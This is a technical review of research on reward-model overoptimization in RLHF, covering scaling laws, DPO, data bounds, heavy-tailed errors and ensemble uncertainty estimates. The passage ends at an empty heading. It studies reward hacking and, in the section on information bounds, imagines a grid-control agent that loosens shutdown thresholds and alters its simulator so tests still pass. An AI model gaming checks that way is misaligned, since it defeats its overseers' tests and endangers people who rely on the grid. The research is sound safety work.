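Researchers who study overoptimization in language models usually fix one gold reward, then vary the amount of preference data, the size of the proxy and the strength of the optimization. In most settings they have tried, the gold reward rises and then falls as optimization gets stronger. More data and larger proxies help, and the measurements don't rule out that the proxies just need more of both. But the theory that best fits the effect of data assumes that people's verdicts on some responses carry no information about others, which is a poor prior.

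### The two curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Gao and colleagues kept the same 6-billion-parameter gold model throughout. To compare proxy sizes, they trained each proxy on 90,000 labelled pairs and optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against it. They then plotted the average gold reward against $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. One formula fits best-of-n and another fits reinforcement learning:

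$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early rise and $\beta$ sets the later loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to the starting policy's level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to that level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

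With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, best-of-n would peak at about $n=1{,}400$ with a gain of 1.25. The gain would still be 1.16 at $n=60{,}000$ and would not reach zero until about 200 billion samples. Overoptimizing with best-of-n therefore reduces the gain fairly slowly as $n$ grows.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own scores.

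$\beta$ fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ worked for every proxy size, so larger proxies differed mainly in how far optimization could go before the gold reward dropped. The size of the language model mattered much less. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter model, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

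The effect of data was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Beyond that point all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Gao and colleagues also checked whether the small datasets had given the network too few training steps, and found that the problem was too little data. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655.

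The usual safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence from the initial policy, did no better than stopping training early. The penalized policy ended training closer to the initial policy, but its gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same as without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

They attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the training data, since independent Gaussian noise in the proxy couldn't cause it. Their example is length, which the optimizer increases past the point where longer answers are better.

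If that is right, the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with fresh comparisons and a new proxy each time, would add $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold reward. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also blame the shift in responses. They retrain the proxy during optimization without collecting new labels, giving more weight to the old comparisons that resemble the policy's current responses. With plenty of data on every kind of response and a model class that contains the true reward, any weighting would lead to the same reward. So if reweighting helps, either the class leaves out the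 true reward or there is too little data on responses like the policy's current ones.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

DPO and similar methods also overoptimize, even though they train the language model directly on comparisons and no optimizer searches for responses that a finished proxy overrates. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of the KL constraint. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

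For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the constraint loosened. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, though a quadratic in $d$ did about as well.

When the constraint was loose, the models performed best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse, even though every further comparison was new to them. This result counts against the view that proxies only need more data, but it doesn't refute it. In these methods, each new comparison also moves the policy further from its starting point, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more optimization.

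Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with an example involving three possible responses. One person prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has compared the third with either. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the first two. A policy that gives each of them a probability of one half minimizes the loss, but so does a policy that gives both the same tiny probability and puts nearly all the probability on the third.

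The network and the optimizer affect which of these policies training finds, as they did when accuracy and length always rose together. In a toy environment with a single comparison, all three methods moved a good deal of probability to sequences outside the data, and both sequences in the comparison became less likely.

They also measured how well a response's length predicts its implicit reward. Length predicted it much better in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. They hypothesize that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features. But a network with a billion parameters can surely represent a reward that depends less on length, so representing one isn't the obstacle. Size seems to affect which of the rewards it can represent the network learns. If so, the small model's problem is partly its prior. Length also isn't the only shortcut, since adding a correction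 for length to the objective didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

### How much more data buys

Aouad and colleagues asked how far $M$ comparisons can raise the gold reward at all. Their answer is that, up to a constant, the largest possible gain grows as

$$\sigma\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the gold rewards. In their model there is a large pool of responses, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from the same Gaussian. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability $p$. The proof has two ceilings and a construction that comes close to them.

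The first ceiling comes from $K$. The starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so the reward it gets has the same Gaussian distribution as the pool. A standard inequality limits how far an average can rise when one policy replaces another. For any positive number $t$,

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

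The second ceiling comes from the data. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and about $2pM$ of those are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The learner can't do better than the best relevant response in the comparisons, and the best of $N$ Gaussian draws exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ on average. This gives the limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ from the previous section.

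Aouad and colleagues show that a learner can get close to the ceiling by comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses. With $M = 300{,}000$ comparisons, the learner can fully rank 774 responses. It then picks the highest-ranked one that is relevant to the prompt. Because $\log\sqrt M$ is half of $\log M$, its gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the ceiling when the budgets are large. If the labels are noisy, ranking responses by the share of comparisons they win gives nearly the same result, given enough comparisons.

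Their experiment used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the gold reward model and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them, giving 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. To test each proxy, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n for values of $n$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any $n$. They also tried tilting, which reweights the responses by the exponential of their proxy reward to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

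They then fitted $a+b\,f(M)$ to the peaks for four choices of $f$. The table gives R-squared, the share of the variation that each fit explains.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noiseless | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
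| 4B | Noiseless | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The peak clearly doesn't grow in proportion to $M$ or to its square root, but it is much harder to tell whether it grows as $\log M$ or as $\sqrt{\log M}$. If the two curves are matched at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, they differ by at most about 4 per cent of the total rise between those points. For the smallest proxy, paired tests found no significant difference between them, and with noisy labels $\log M$ fitted slightly better. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better.

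Taken at face value, the law puts a high price on improvement. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the peak gain by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 300{,}000}{\log 30{,}000}}=\sqrt{\frac{12.61}{10.31}}\approx1.106$$

so ten times as much data buys about 10.6 per cent more. A gain 20 per cent larger would take 2.8 million comparisons, and one 50 per cent larger would take about 12 billion. These figures ignore $p$ and the fitted intercept. If $p$ is 0.01, the theoretical ceiling rises by 17 per cent instead of 10.6, which is better but still a poor return on ten times the work.

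Aouad and colleagues also increased the number of prompts along with the number of comparisons, so the 600 comparisons used to train one proxy covered only two prompts, while the 300,000 used to train another covered 1,000. The improvement could come mostly from the greater variety of prompts. In that case, a proxy trained on 300,000 comparisons spread over 100,000 prompts might do much better than the law predicts.

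### The prior inside the bound

Aouad and colleagues' upper limit holds for every learning method, but its proof assumes a prior under which the responses' rewards are independent. With that prior, a learner that finds one polite, accurate answer to be good can infer nothing about any other polite, accurate answer. The limit therefore leaves open whether a different prior could help.

A learner that can generalize isn't bound by the data ceiling. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of ten independent features and the learner knows this. A rough calculation suggests 1,000 comparisons between random responses would determine the weights well enough for the learned reward to correlate at about 0.99 with the true one. The learner can then score responses that nobody has compared. Choosing the best of a million would gain about 4.8 standard deviations, and a longer search would gain more. If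 rewards were independent across responses, 1,000 comparisons could yield a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, even if every response were relevant to the prompt. The ceiling set by $K$ still applies, since that half of the proof doesn't assume this independence.

The experiment breaks the assumption because the 128 test prompts were new, so the proxies had seen no comparison involving any of the test responses. If we read the model literally, the gain should have been zero, so the measured gains must have come entirely from generalization, which the model excludes. Aouad and colleagues describe $p$ as a stylized measure of how well preference data carry over between prompts. On that reading, the pool contains kinds of response instead of individual texts. This makes the model more plausible, but the result then depends on which responses the network treats as the same kind.

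The good fit therefore supports the curve more than the derivation, since many processes flatten out this way and a formula with two free coefficients can follow most of them over ten data points. The fit does not show that reward models treat responses as unrelated. It also does not show that growth is always slow, since a better prior could change the growth, as Yang and colleagues' results with preserved pretrained features suggest.

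The law also concerns the height of the peak and not the fall after it, which scarce data alone can't explain.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Developers rely on a KL penalty to keep the policy where the proxy is accurate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this fails if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows.

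Suppose the starting policy produces a response whose error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. If the policy changes so that one response in a thousand has an error above 10,000, the average proxy reward rises by about 15, and the KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.02 nats. If instead one response in 100,000 has an error above a million, the average rises by the same amount and the divergence drops to 0.0003 nats. Nearly all the responses are unchanged, so the true reward hardly moves. With Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 15 would take at least 112 nats, and the KL penalty would prevent it.

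The theorem establishes that such policies exist, but training may never find one. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors instead have light tails and are independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

They then examined two real reward models, Starling, which has 7 billion parameters, and another with 1.4 billion. Starling's scores looked roughly Gaussian on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, but its scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. They also used a method designed for attacking language models to search for high-scoring strings. The best string they found was so improbable that using it for 1 per cent of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence, but it would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

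So the KL penalty probably isn't failing for this reason in current reward models, but the evidence is incomplete. A sample of 16,000 responses would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million event, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. Also, only the scores were measured, not their errors, though a light-tailed score usually means a light-tailed error.

If the tails are light, something else has to account for Gao and colleagues' falling curves. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true reward, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make responses worse. They give an example of how much dependence matters even without any bias. True rewards are Gaussian with variance 1. The proxy is exact for responses with rewards above 1 or below −1, and for those in between it adds Gaussian noise with variance 4. Almost every response with a very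 high score is then a mediocre one with a lucky error, and its true reward is at most 1, however hard the selection. (They give the limit as 0, but very high scores favour the top of the middle range, so it should be 1.)

Putting an upper bound on rewards would rule out the heavy-tailed failure, but the bound is another assumption about what people want. Kwa and colleagues mention the example of a share-trading program. Real profits are heavy-tailed, and a capped reward would give the program no incentive to avoid very large losses or seek very large gains.

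### How many bits a safe reward needs

The theorem of Marklund and colleagues on fixed proxies also assumes that rewards are independent. It sets a lower limit on the information about the true reward $r^*$ that a safe proxy $\hat r$ must carry:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

The left side is the number of bits the proxy carries about the true reward. $V^\dagger$ is the lowest acceptable average reward. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximizes a reward unrelated to what people want. $\text{Bern}(q)$ is a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability $q$. $p_{\text{att}}$ is the chance that the agent can bring about the easiest outcome if it tries.

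Suppose the acceptable reward is 0.5 and $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01. The divergence is then about 2.3 bits, roughly the information needed to identify one good outcome. But that outcome may be unattainable, so the designer has to identify alternatives. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the total is about 2.3 million bits. A comparison conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is fewer than some developers now collect. If the chance were one in a billion, the designer would need at least 2.3 billion comparisons.

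Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that rewards aren't really independent and extend the theorem to a simple kind of generalization. They divide the outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and rewards in different cells are independent. The formula stays the same, except that $p_{\text{att}}$ now refers to reaching at least one outcome in a cell. They argue that this helps little, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable, so if one outcome in a cell is out of reach, the others are too.

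That is reasonable for small cells but wrong for large ones. In their own example, an agent runs the software for an electricity grid. If one cell contains every future in which the grid works safely and people remain in control of it, a capable agent can almost always reach some member of the cell, so $p_{\text{att}}$ is close to 1 and a few bits are enough. But the theorem assumes that everyone already knows the cells' boundaries. The information the designer no longer has to send must come from the prior, and if the prior's boundaries are bad, the large cell may include futures that people would hate.

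The same example shows how that could happen. An agent rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, and then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass.

They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However few bits the designer can send, optimizing some proxy to some limited degree does better than a policy chosen with no information, provided that not all such policies are equally good in practice. This matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. The result doesn't establish where a developer should stop optimizing or whether the proxy they have is suitable.

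### Neural networks as stand-ins for people

In most of these measurements, the gold reward is itself a neural network fitted to preferences, so it may be easier for the proxies to imitate than human values would be. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the usual defence, that experimenters make the gold model much larger than the proxy to mimic preferences too complex for a finite network. But a larger gold model may still be the same kind of model as the proxy. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture for both the gold model and the proxies, and they say their results might not carry over to people because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. Aouad and colleagues did use different model families for the gold model and the proxies.

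If the proxies share the gold model's inductive bias, these experiments understate the errors that bias would cause in modeling people's preferences. The experiments also leave out the difference between what annotators choose and what they want, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition.

But a neural gold reward can also mislead in the other direction, by having quirks that no person shares. Gao and colleagues print the responses that best-of-n picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With a thousand, it picked a confused description of a tornado, which scored −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a statement about potholes damaging vehicles, which scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer. Here, part of what the experiment counts as recovery is an error in the gold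 model. This is only one prompt, and Gao and colleagues note that results for single prompts are much less regular than the averages.

Researchers use neural gold rewards because human evaluation is slow and expensive. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) says that human evaluation can't supply scores quickly enough to follow a training run, and that nearly all earlier work relied on synthetic settings for this reason. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) still used a gold model to evaluate their method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that larger policies and larger judges were both associated with higher gold ratings, but it used the learned evaluator that produced those ratings to choose which checkpoints to report, and it fitted six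 coefficients to 16 configurations.

Some evidence from human judges predates the synthetic experiments. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers optimized language models to different degrees against one reward model and asked people to compare the models' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. So the rise and fall in quality isn't an artefact of using a network as the judge.

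The human result is less useful for finding the cause because the people who labelled the summaries agreed with one another only 66.9 per cent of the time. Noise or bias in their judgements could have caused some of the fall, whatever the network's prior. Gao and colleagues' labels, by contrast, always followed the gold reward.

A third approach uses tasks whose answers a program can check. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answer reasoning problems, used a public reward model to choose among up to 512 responses, and counted how many chosen answers were correct.

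| Test | Highest accuracy at any $n$ (%) | Accuracy at $n=512$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 |

These falls are large for so little optimization, since best-of-512 has a KL divergence of only about 5.2 nats. The gold reward here is whether the answer is right, so it has no network quirks to imitate, and noisy judging can't explain the falls. This is the best evidence that overoptimization doesn't depend on how experimenters build the gold reward.

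This result is weaker evidence about the prior, because the reward model was trained to predict which responses people prefer, while the test counted correct final answers. People often prefer a well-presented wrong answer to a terse right one, so optimizing the learned reward could still reduce accuracy even if the learner had an excellent prior over human preferences. To distinguish a poor prior from this mismatch, researchers would have to train a reward model on comparisons in which the correct answer always wins, and then repeat the search.

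## Whether uncertainty estimates catch the errors that optimization finds

If overoptimization arose only because many reward functions fit the same comparisons, and nothing was wrong with the prior or the class of reward functions, the plausible rewards would disagree about the responses that the proxy overrates. A good approximation to the posterior would show high variance on those responses, and a developer could steer away from them. But if the plausible rewards all share an error, the variance stays low and the developer can't use it to detect the error.

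Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data could remove, unlike the randomness in people's answers. Several methods estimate it, and experiments since 2022 have tested whether the estimates are high where the proxy is wrong.

### How the methods work

The simplest way to estimate uncertainty is with an ensemble. Developers train $K$ reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, so the models start with different output layers and see the data in a different order. The mean of the $K$ scores is the reward, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty estimate.

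Training on comparisons doesn't fix a zero point for the scores. If one ensemble member scores two responses 1 and 3 and another scores them 101 and 103, the standard deviation for each response is about 71, even though both members score the second response 2 points higher. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solved this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls every member's scores towards zero.

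Training many large networks takes a lot of compute, so the members of an ensemble often share most of their weights. *RewardUQ*, which compares uncertainty methods, covers two such designs. In a head ensemble, the members are small networks that take the same frozen features as input. A penalty keeps each member near its own random starting weights so that the members stay different. In an adapter ensemble, each member has its own low-rank adapter (LoRA) and output layer, so the members' features can differ too.

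Dropout needs only one network to estimate uncertainty. It scores the same response several times, setting a random selection of the network's internal values to zero each time, and uses the spread of the scores as the uncertainty estimate.

The Laplace approximation, which Chu and Ghahramani used for Gaussian processes, also works on a network's output layer. Let $z$ be the features of a response, and let $d_i$ be the features of the preferred response in comparison $i$ minus those of the rejected one. If each output weight has a Gaussian prior with variance $1/\lambda$, the variance of the reward is

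$$u^2=z^{\top}H^{-1}z,\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum_iP_i(1-P_i)\,d_id_i^{\top}$$

where $P_i$ is the predicted probability of the observed answer. Each comparison adds to $H$ in the direction $d_i$, so it lowers the variance in that direction and leaves it unchanged at right angles. To get the variance of the gap between two responses, we replace $z$ with the difference between their features.

In the earlier example, where accuracy and length always rise together, 1,000 comparisons with $\lambda=1$ cut the standard deviation to 0.1 for the gap they test, but leave it at 1.4 for the gap between an accurate response and a long one. So the method correctly assigns high uncertainty to the comparison that nobody made. The method fails if the features miss a distinction, because it assigns zero variance to the gap between two responses with identical features.

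*RewardUQ* replaces every $P_i(1-P_i)$ with 1 to save computation. The true value never exceeds 0.25, so this counts each comparison as at least four and makes the uncertainty estimates too small. Rescaling them can correct this overconfidence on average, but it can't restore the differences in weight between clear and ambiguous comparisons.

### Disagreement and error

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) first tested ensembles by using disagreement among their members to select training data. The data were human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, and the main reward model had 417 million parameters. The members differed in their output layers and in the comparisons used to train them. At each step, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and obtained the human label for the one on which the members disagreed most. After 4,096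 labels, the model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

To find out why, they trained a reward model on the full dataset and treated its predicted probabilities as the true ones. They drew new labels from those probabilities, trained ensembles on part of the data, and checked whether the members disagreed more where the ensemble's prediction was further from the true probability. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13 per cent of the variation in error. The labels followed the Bradley-Terry rule exactly, so a wrong observation model can't be the reason for the weak correlation.

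These correlations may not mean the uncertainty estimates are poor, because even a perfect posterior gives only the typical size of an error. If every comparison were equally uncertain, the correlation would be zero. Suppose instead that the true variances follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about a third of them differing from the median by a factor of more than 2.7. By a rough calculation, a perfect posterior would then reach a correlation of only about 0.4. Nobody knows how much the true variances differ in this dataset, so 0.36 could be poor or close to the best possible.

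Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too alike because they all started from one pretrained model. They point out that Christiano and colleagues, who trained their networks from scratch, found that choosing questions by disagreement helped on about three quarters of their robot and Atari tasks. If they are right, staying close to the pretrained model reduces the number of comparisons developers need, but it also makes the members agree on responses that the comparisons don't cover.

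### Ensembles under optimization

Unlike Gleave and Irving, Coste and colleagues optimized a policy, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, and they trained proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on its judgements of responses to 46,000 prompts. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. Each ensemble had five members, which started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data with different seeds.

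They compared three ways of combining the ensemble members' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With best-of-$n$ up to $n=12{,}500$, or 8.4 nats, and proxies of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold reward over single proxies by about 30 per cent with clean labels and by up to about 75 per cent with flipped labels. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization in either case, while the plain mean overoptimized only with flipped labels.

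With reinforcement learning, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization on their own and eliminated it when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. Eliminating it with a single proxy required a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

The best evidence that disagreement between ensemble members catches real errors comes from the variance of their scores during training. With flipped labels, this variance rose by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy maximized the mean, but by only about 20 per cent when the policy maximized the penalized score. Maximizing the mean had moved the policy towards responses on which the members disagreed, and keeping it away from those responses improved the gold reward.

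With clean labels, averaging alone prevented the fall, which fits the explanation that reward models fail because they are point estimates. With flipped labels, the observation model was also wrong. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, people rarely make mistakes when the gap in reward is large, but here a quarter of the labels were wrong however large the gap. Every ensemble member learned from the same wrong labels, which could explain why averaging was no longer enough.

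An ensemble that needs much less compute may provide some of the same benefit. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three linear output layers on one shared network of 1.3 billion parameters, which also reduced overoptimization in reinforcement learning. The gold reward was a larger model from the same family, OPT, which may have made it unusually easy for the proxy to approximate.

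### Varying the pretraining seed

To test the suspicion about shared pretraining directly, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned every model five times for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue, and writing summaries consistent with their source. This gave 25 reward models per task and size.

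On held-out data the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At 3 billion parameters, for example, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Their scores diverged when one reward model selected the best of several responses. Models from the same pretraining run as the selecting model tended to overestimate the chosen response too, while models from other runs scored it significantly lower. For Reddit summaries and dialogue, two models from different runs chose different winners from 16 responses more than half the time, at every model size. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement, especially with a weak KL penalty.

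An ensemble of reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model assigns low uncertainty to some predictions that depend on the random seed used in pretraining. In Gaussian-process terms, each pretraining run supplies a different kernel, and this ensemble estimates uncertainty under only one. Varying the pretraining seed across the ensemble averages over several kernels.

Ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds did better than ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and both did better than single reward models. Results were evaluated with a larger T5 reward model and with PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on the preference data. Taking the minimum of an ensemble's rewards was worse than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus one standard deviation.

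Even the more diverse ensembles missed some errors. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and the dialogue assistants overused formulaic answers. All the ensemble members gave these outputs high scores. The members shared an architecture, a pretraining corpus and a set of human comparisons, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these. If annotators liked formulaic answers, more diverse pretraining would not fix that error.

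### Comparing the methods

*RewardUQ* (2026) compared head ensembles, adapter ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation under the same conditions. The researchers started from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from versions with up to 8 billion parameters that Skywork had already trained as reward models on 26 million preference pairs. They trained each method on three preference datasets, with 62,000 to 273,000 pairs, and tested it on RewardBench. Each method gave an interval for every reward, and a prediction counted as confident if the intervals of the two responses didn't overlap. The ranking score rose with confident correct predictions and fell with confident wrong ones.

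The Laplace approximation scored highest in most settings, but head ensembles beat it on one dataset. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. Both methods that use frozen features did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. When they started from an ordinary language model, they did worse than adapter ensembles and dropout, which also train the features. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

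This supports the view that the features a reward model starts with matter more than how it approximates the posterior. But a Skywork model has also learned from 26 million more comparisons, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a better prior from that of more data. The researchers also left out optimization so that they could study the uncertainty estimates alone. They used RewardBench, which is a fixed set of pairs, whereas best-of-$n$ favors the responses with the largest overestimates.

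Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model to predict a range of ratings for each response. They then used held-out data to adjust the width so that the range contained the true rating about 90 per cent of the time. To compare methods, they kept the half of the test cases on which each method was most certain and measured how much of the variation in ratings its predictions explained. On the HelpSteer dataset, the share explained was 36 per cent for a random half, 37 for dropout, 40 for an ensemble and 54 for their own method.

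Dropout and the ensemble thus did little better here than choosing at random. Such ranges help find unreliable scores on familiar data, but the 90 per cent guarantee assumes that new responses come from the same source as the held-out ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the shift in responses during policy optimization may weaken this guarantee, and they leave broader tests with reinforcement learning to future work.

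### Errors that every member shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared error limits an ensemble. Let each of $J$ evaluators have errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between two evaluators' errors. The error of their mean score has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

If $\rho=0$, four evaluators cut the variance to a quarter. In an audit of real evaluators from several model families, a panel of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent evaluators, which implies a $\rho$ of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an infinite panel would be equivalent to only 1.8.

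Disagreement within the panel understates the error in its mean score. With $\rho=0.56$, the expected variance among the members' scores is $0.44\sigma^2$. A researcher who assumed the members were independent would divide this by four and estimate the variance of the mean's error as $0.11\sigma^2$. The true variance is $0.67\sigma^2$, about six times as large.

No statistic calculated from the evaluators' scores can detect an error that all the evaluators share. If we add some amount to the true quality of a response and subtract the same amount from every evaluator's error, all the scores stay the same. Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence about quality, which is hard to get. When Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out evaluators as stand-ins for true quality, the rank correlation between them was 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

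They also tested six rules for choosing or combining five evaluators, using each rule to pick one of 32 responses to each of 120 mathematics problems. The plain mean picked a correct answer for 12 problems, and the other rules did so for between 9 and 13, with none reliably different from the mean. The language model solved only about 3 per cent of the problems on a single try, and best-of-32 selection gives a KL divergence of only about 2.5 nats, so these results are weak evidence about the much stronger optimization in Coste and colleagues' experiments. Using five evaluators instead of one raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

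Strong optimization makes errors shared across an ensemble much more harmful. If every member overrates a response by 3, the error multiplies that response's weight in the best policy by $e^{3/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the KL penalty. That factor is about 20 when $\lambda=1$ and about 400 when $\lambda=0.5$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves this exponential growth in the loss from a wrong proxy. It also proves that a growing ensemble approaches the performance of the gold reward if the members' errors are unbiased, but that the problem persists if the members share errors.

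If shared errors matter most, changing the prior should help more than averaging over seeds. Duan and colleagues replaced the output layer with sparse, non-negative factors and provide a comparison. The table gives the percentage of correct choices after training on 40,000 pairs.

| Reward model | Gemma 2B, familiar | Gemma 2B, unfamiliar | Gemma 2 2B, familiar | Gemma 2 2B, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
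| Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 74.5 | 84.2 |
| Ensemble | 69.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 84.9 |
| Yang and colleagues' penalty | 71.5 | 78.7 | 75.8 | 85.5 |
| Sparse factors | 74.2 | 83.6 | 77.2 | 87.8 |

The ensemble slightly improved every result. Preserving the pretrained features or assuming sparse factors helped more, and both amount to changing the prior. Sparse factors also lowered the correlation between score and length from 0.49 to 0.12 on pairs in which the worse response was deliberately made longer and better formatted. In a best-of-$n$ test, selecting by the ordinary reward model led to overoptimization, while the sparse model's scores continued to track the gold reward.

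These results suggest that much of the error was in the prior, but they don't prove it, because the sparse model also differs in its output layer and training. The human evaluation is also limited. Two experts judged 50 pairs of responses, preferring the policy trained with sparse factors 51 per cent of the time and its starting model 31 per cent. They didn't compare the first policy with one trained on an ordinary reward model.

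### One formula for pessimism

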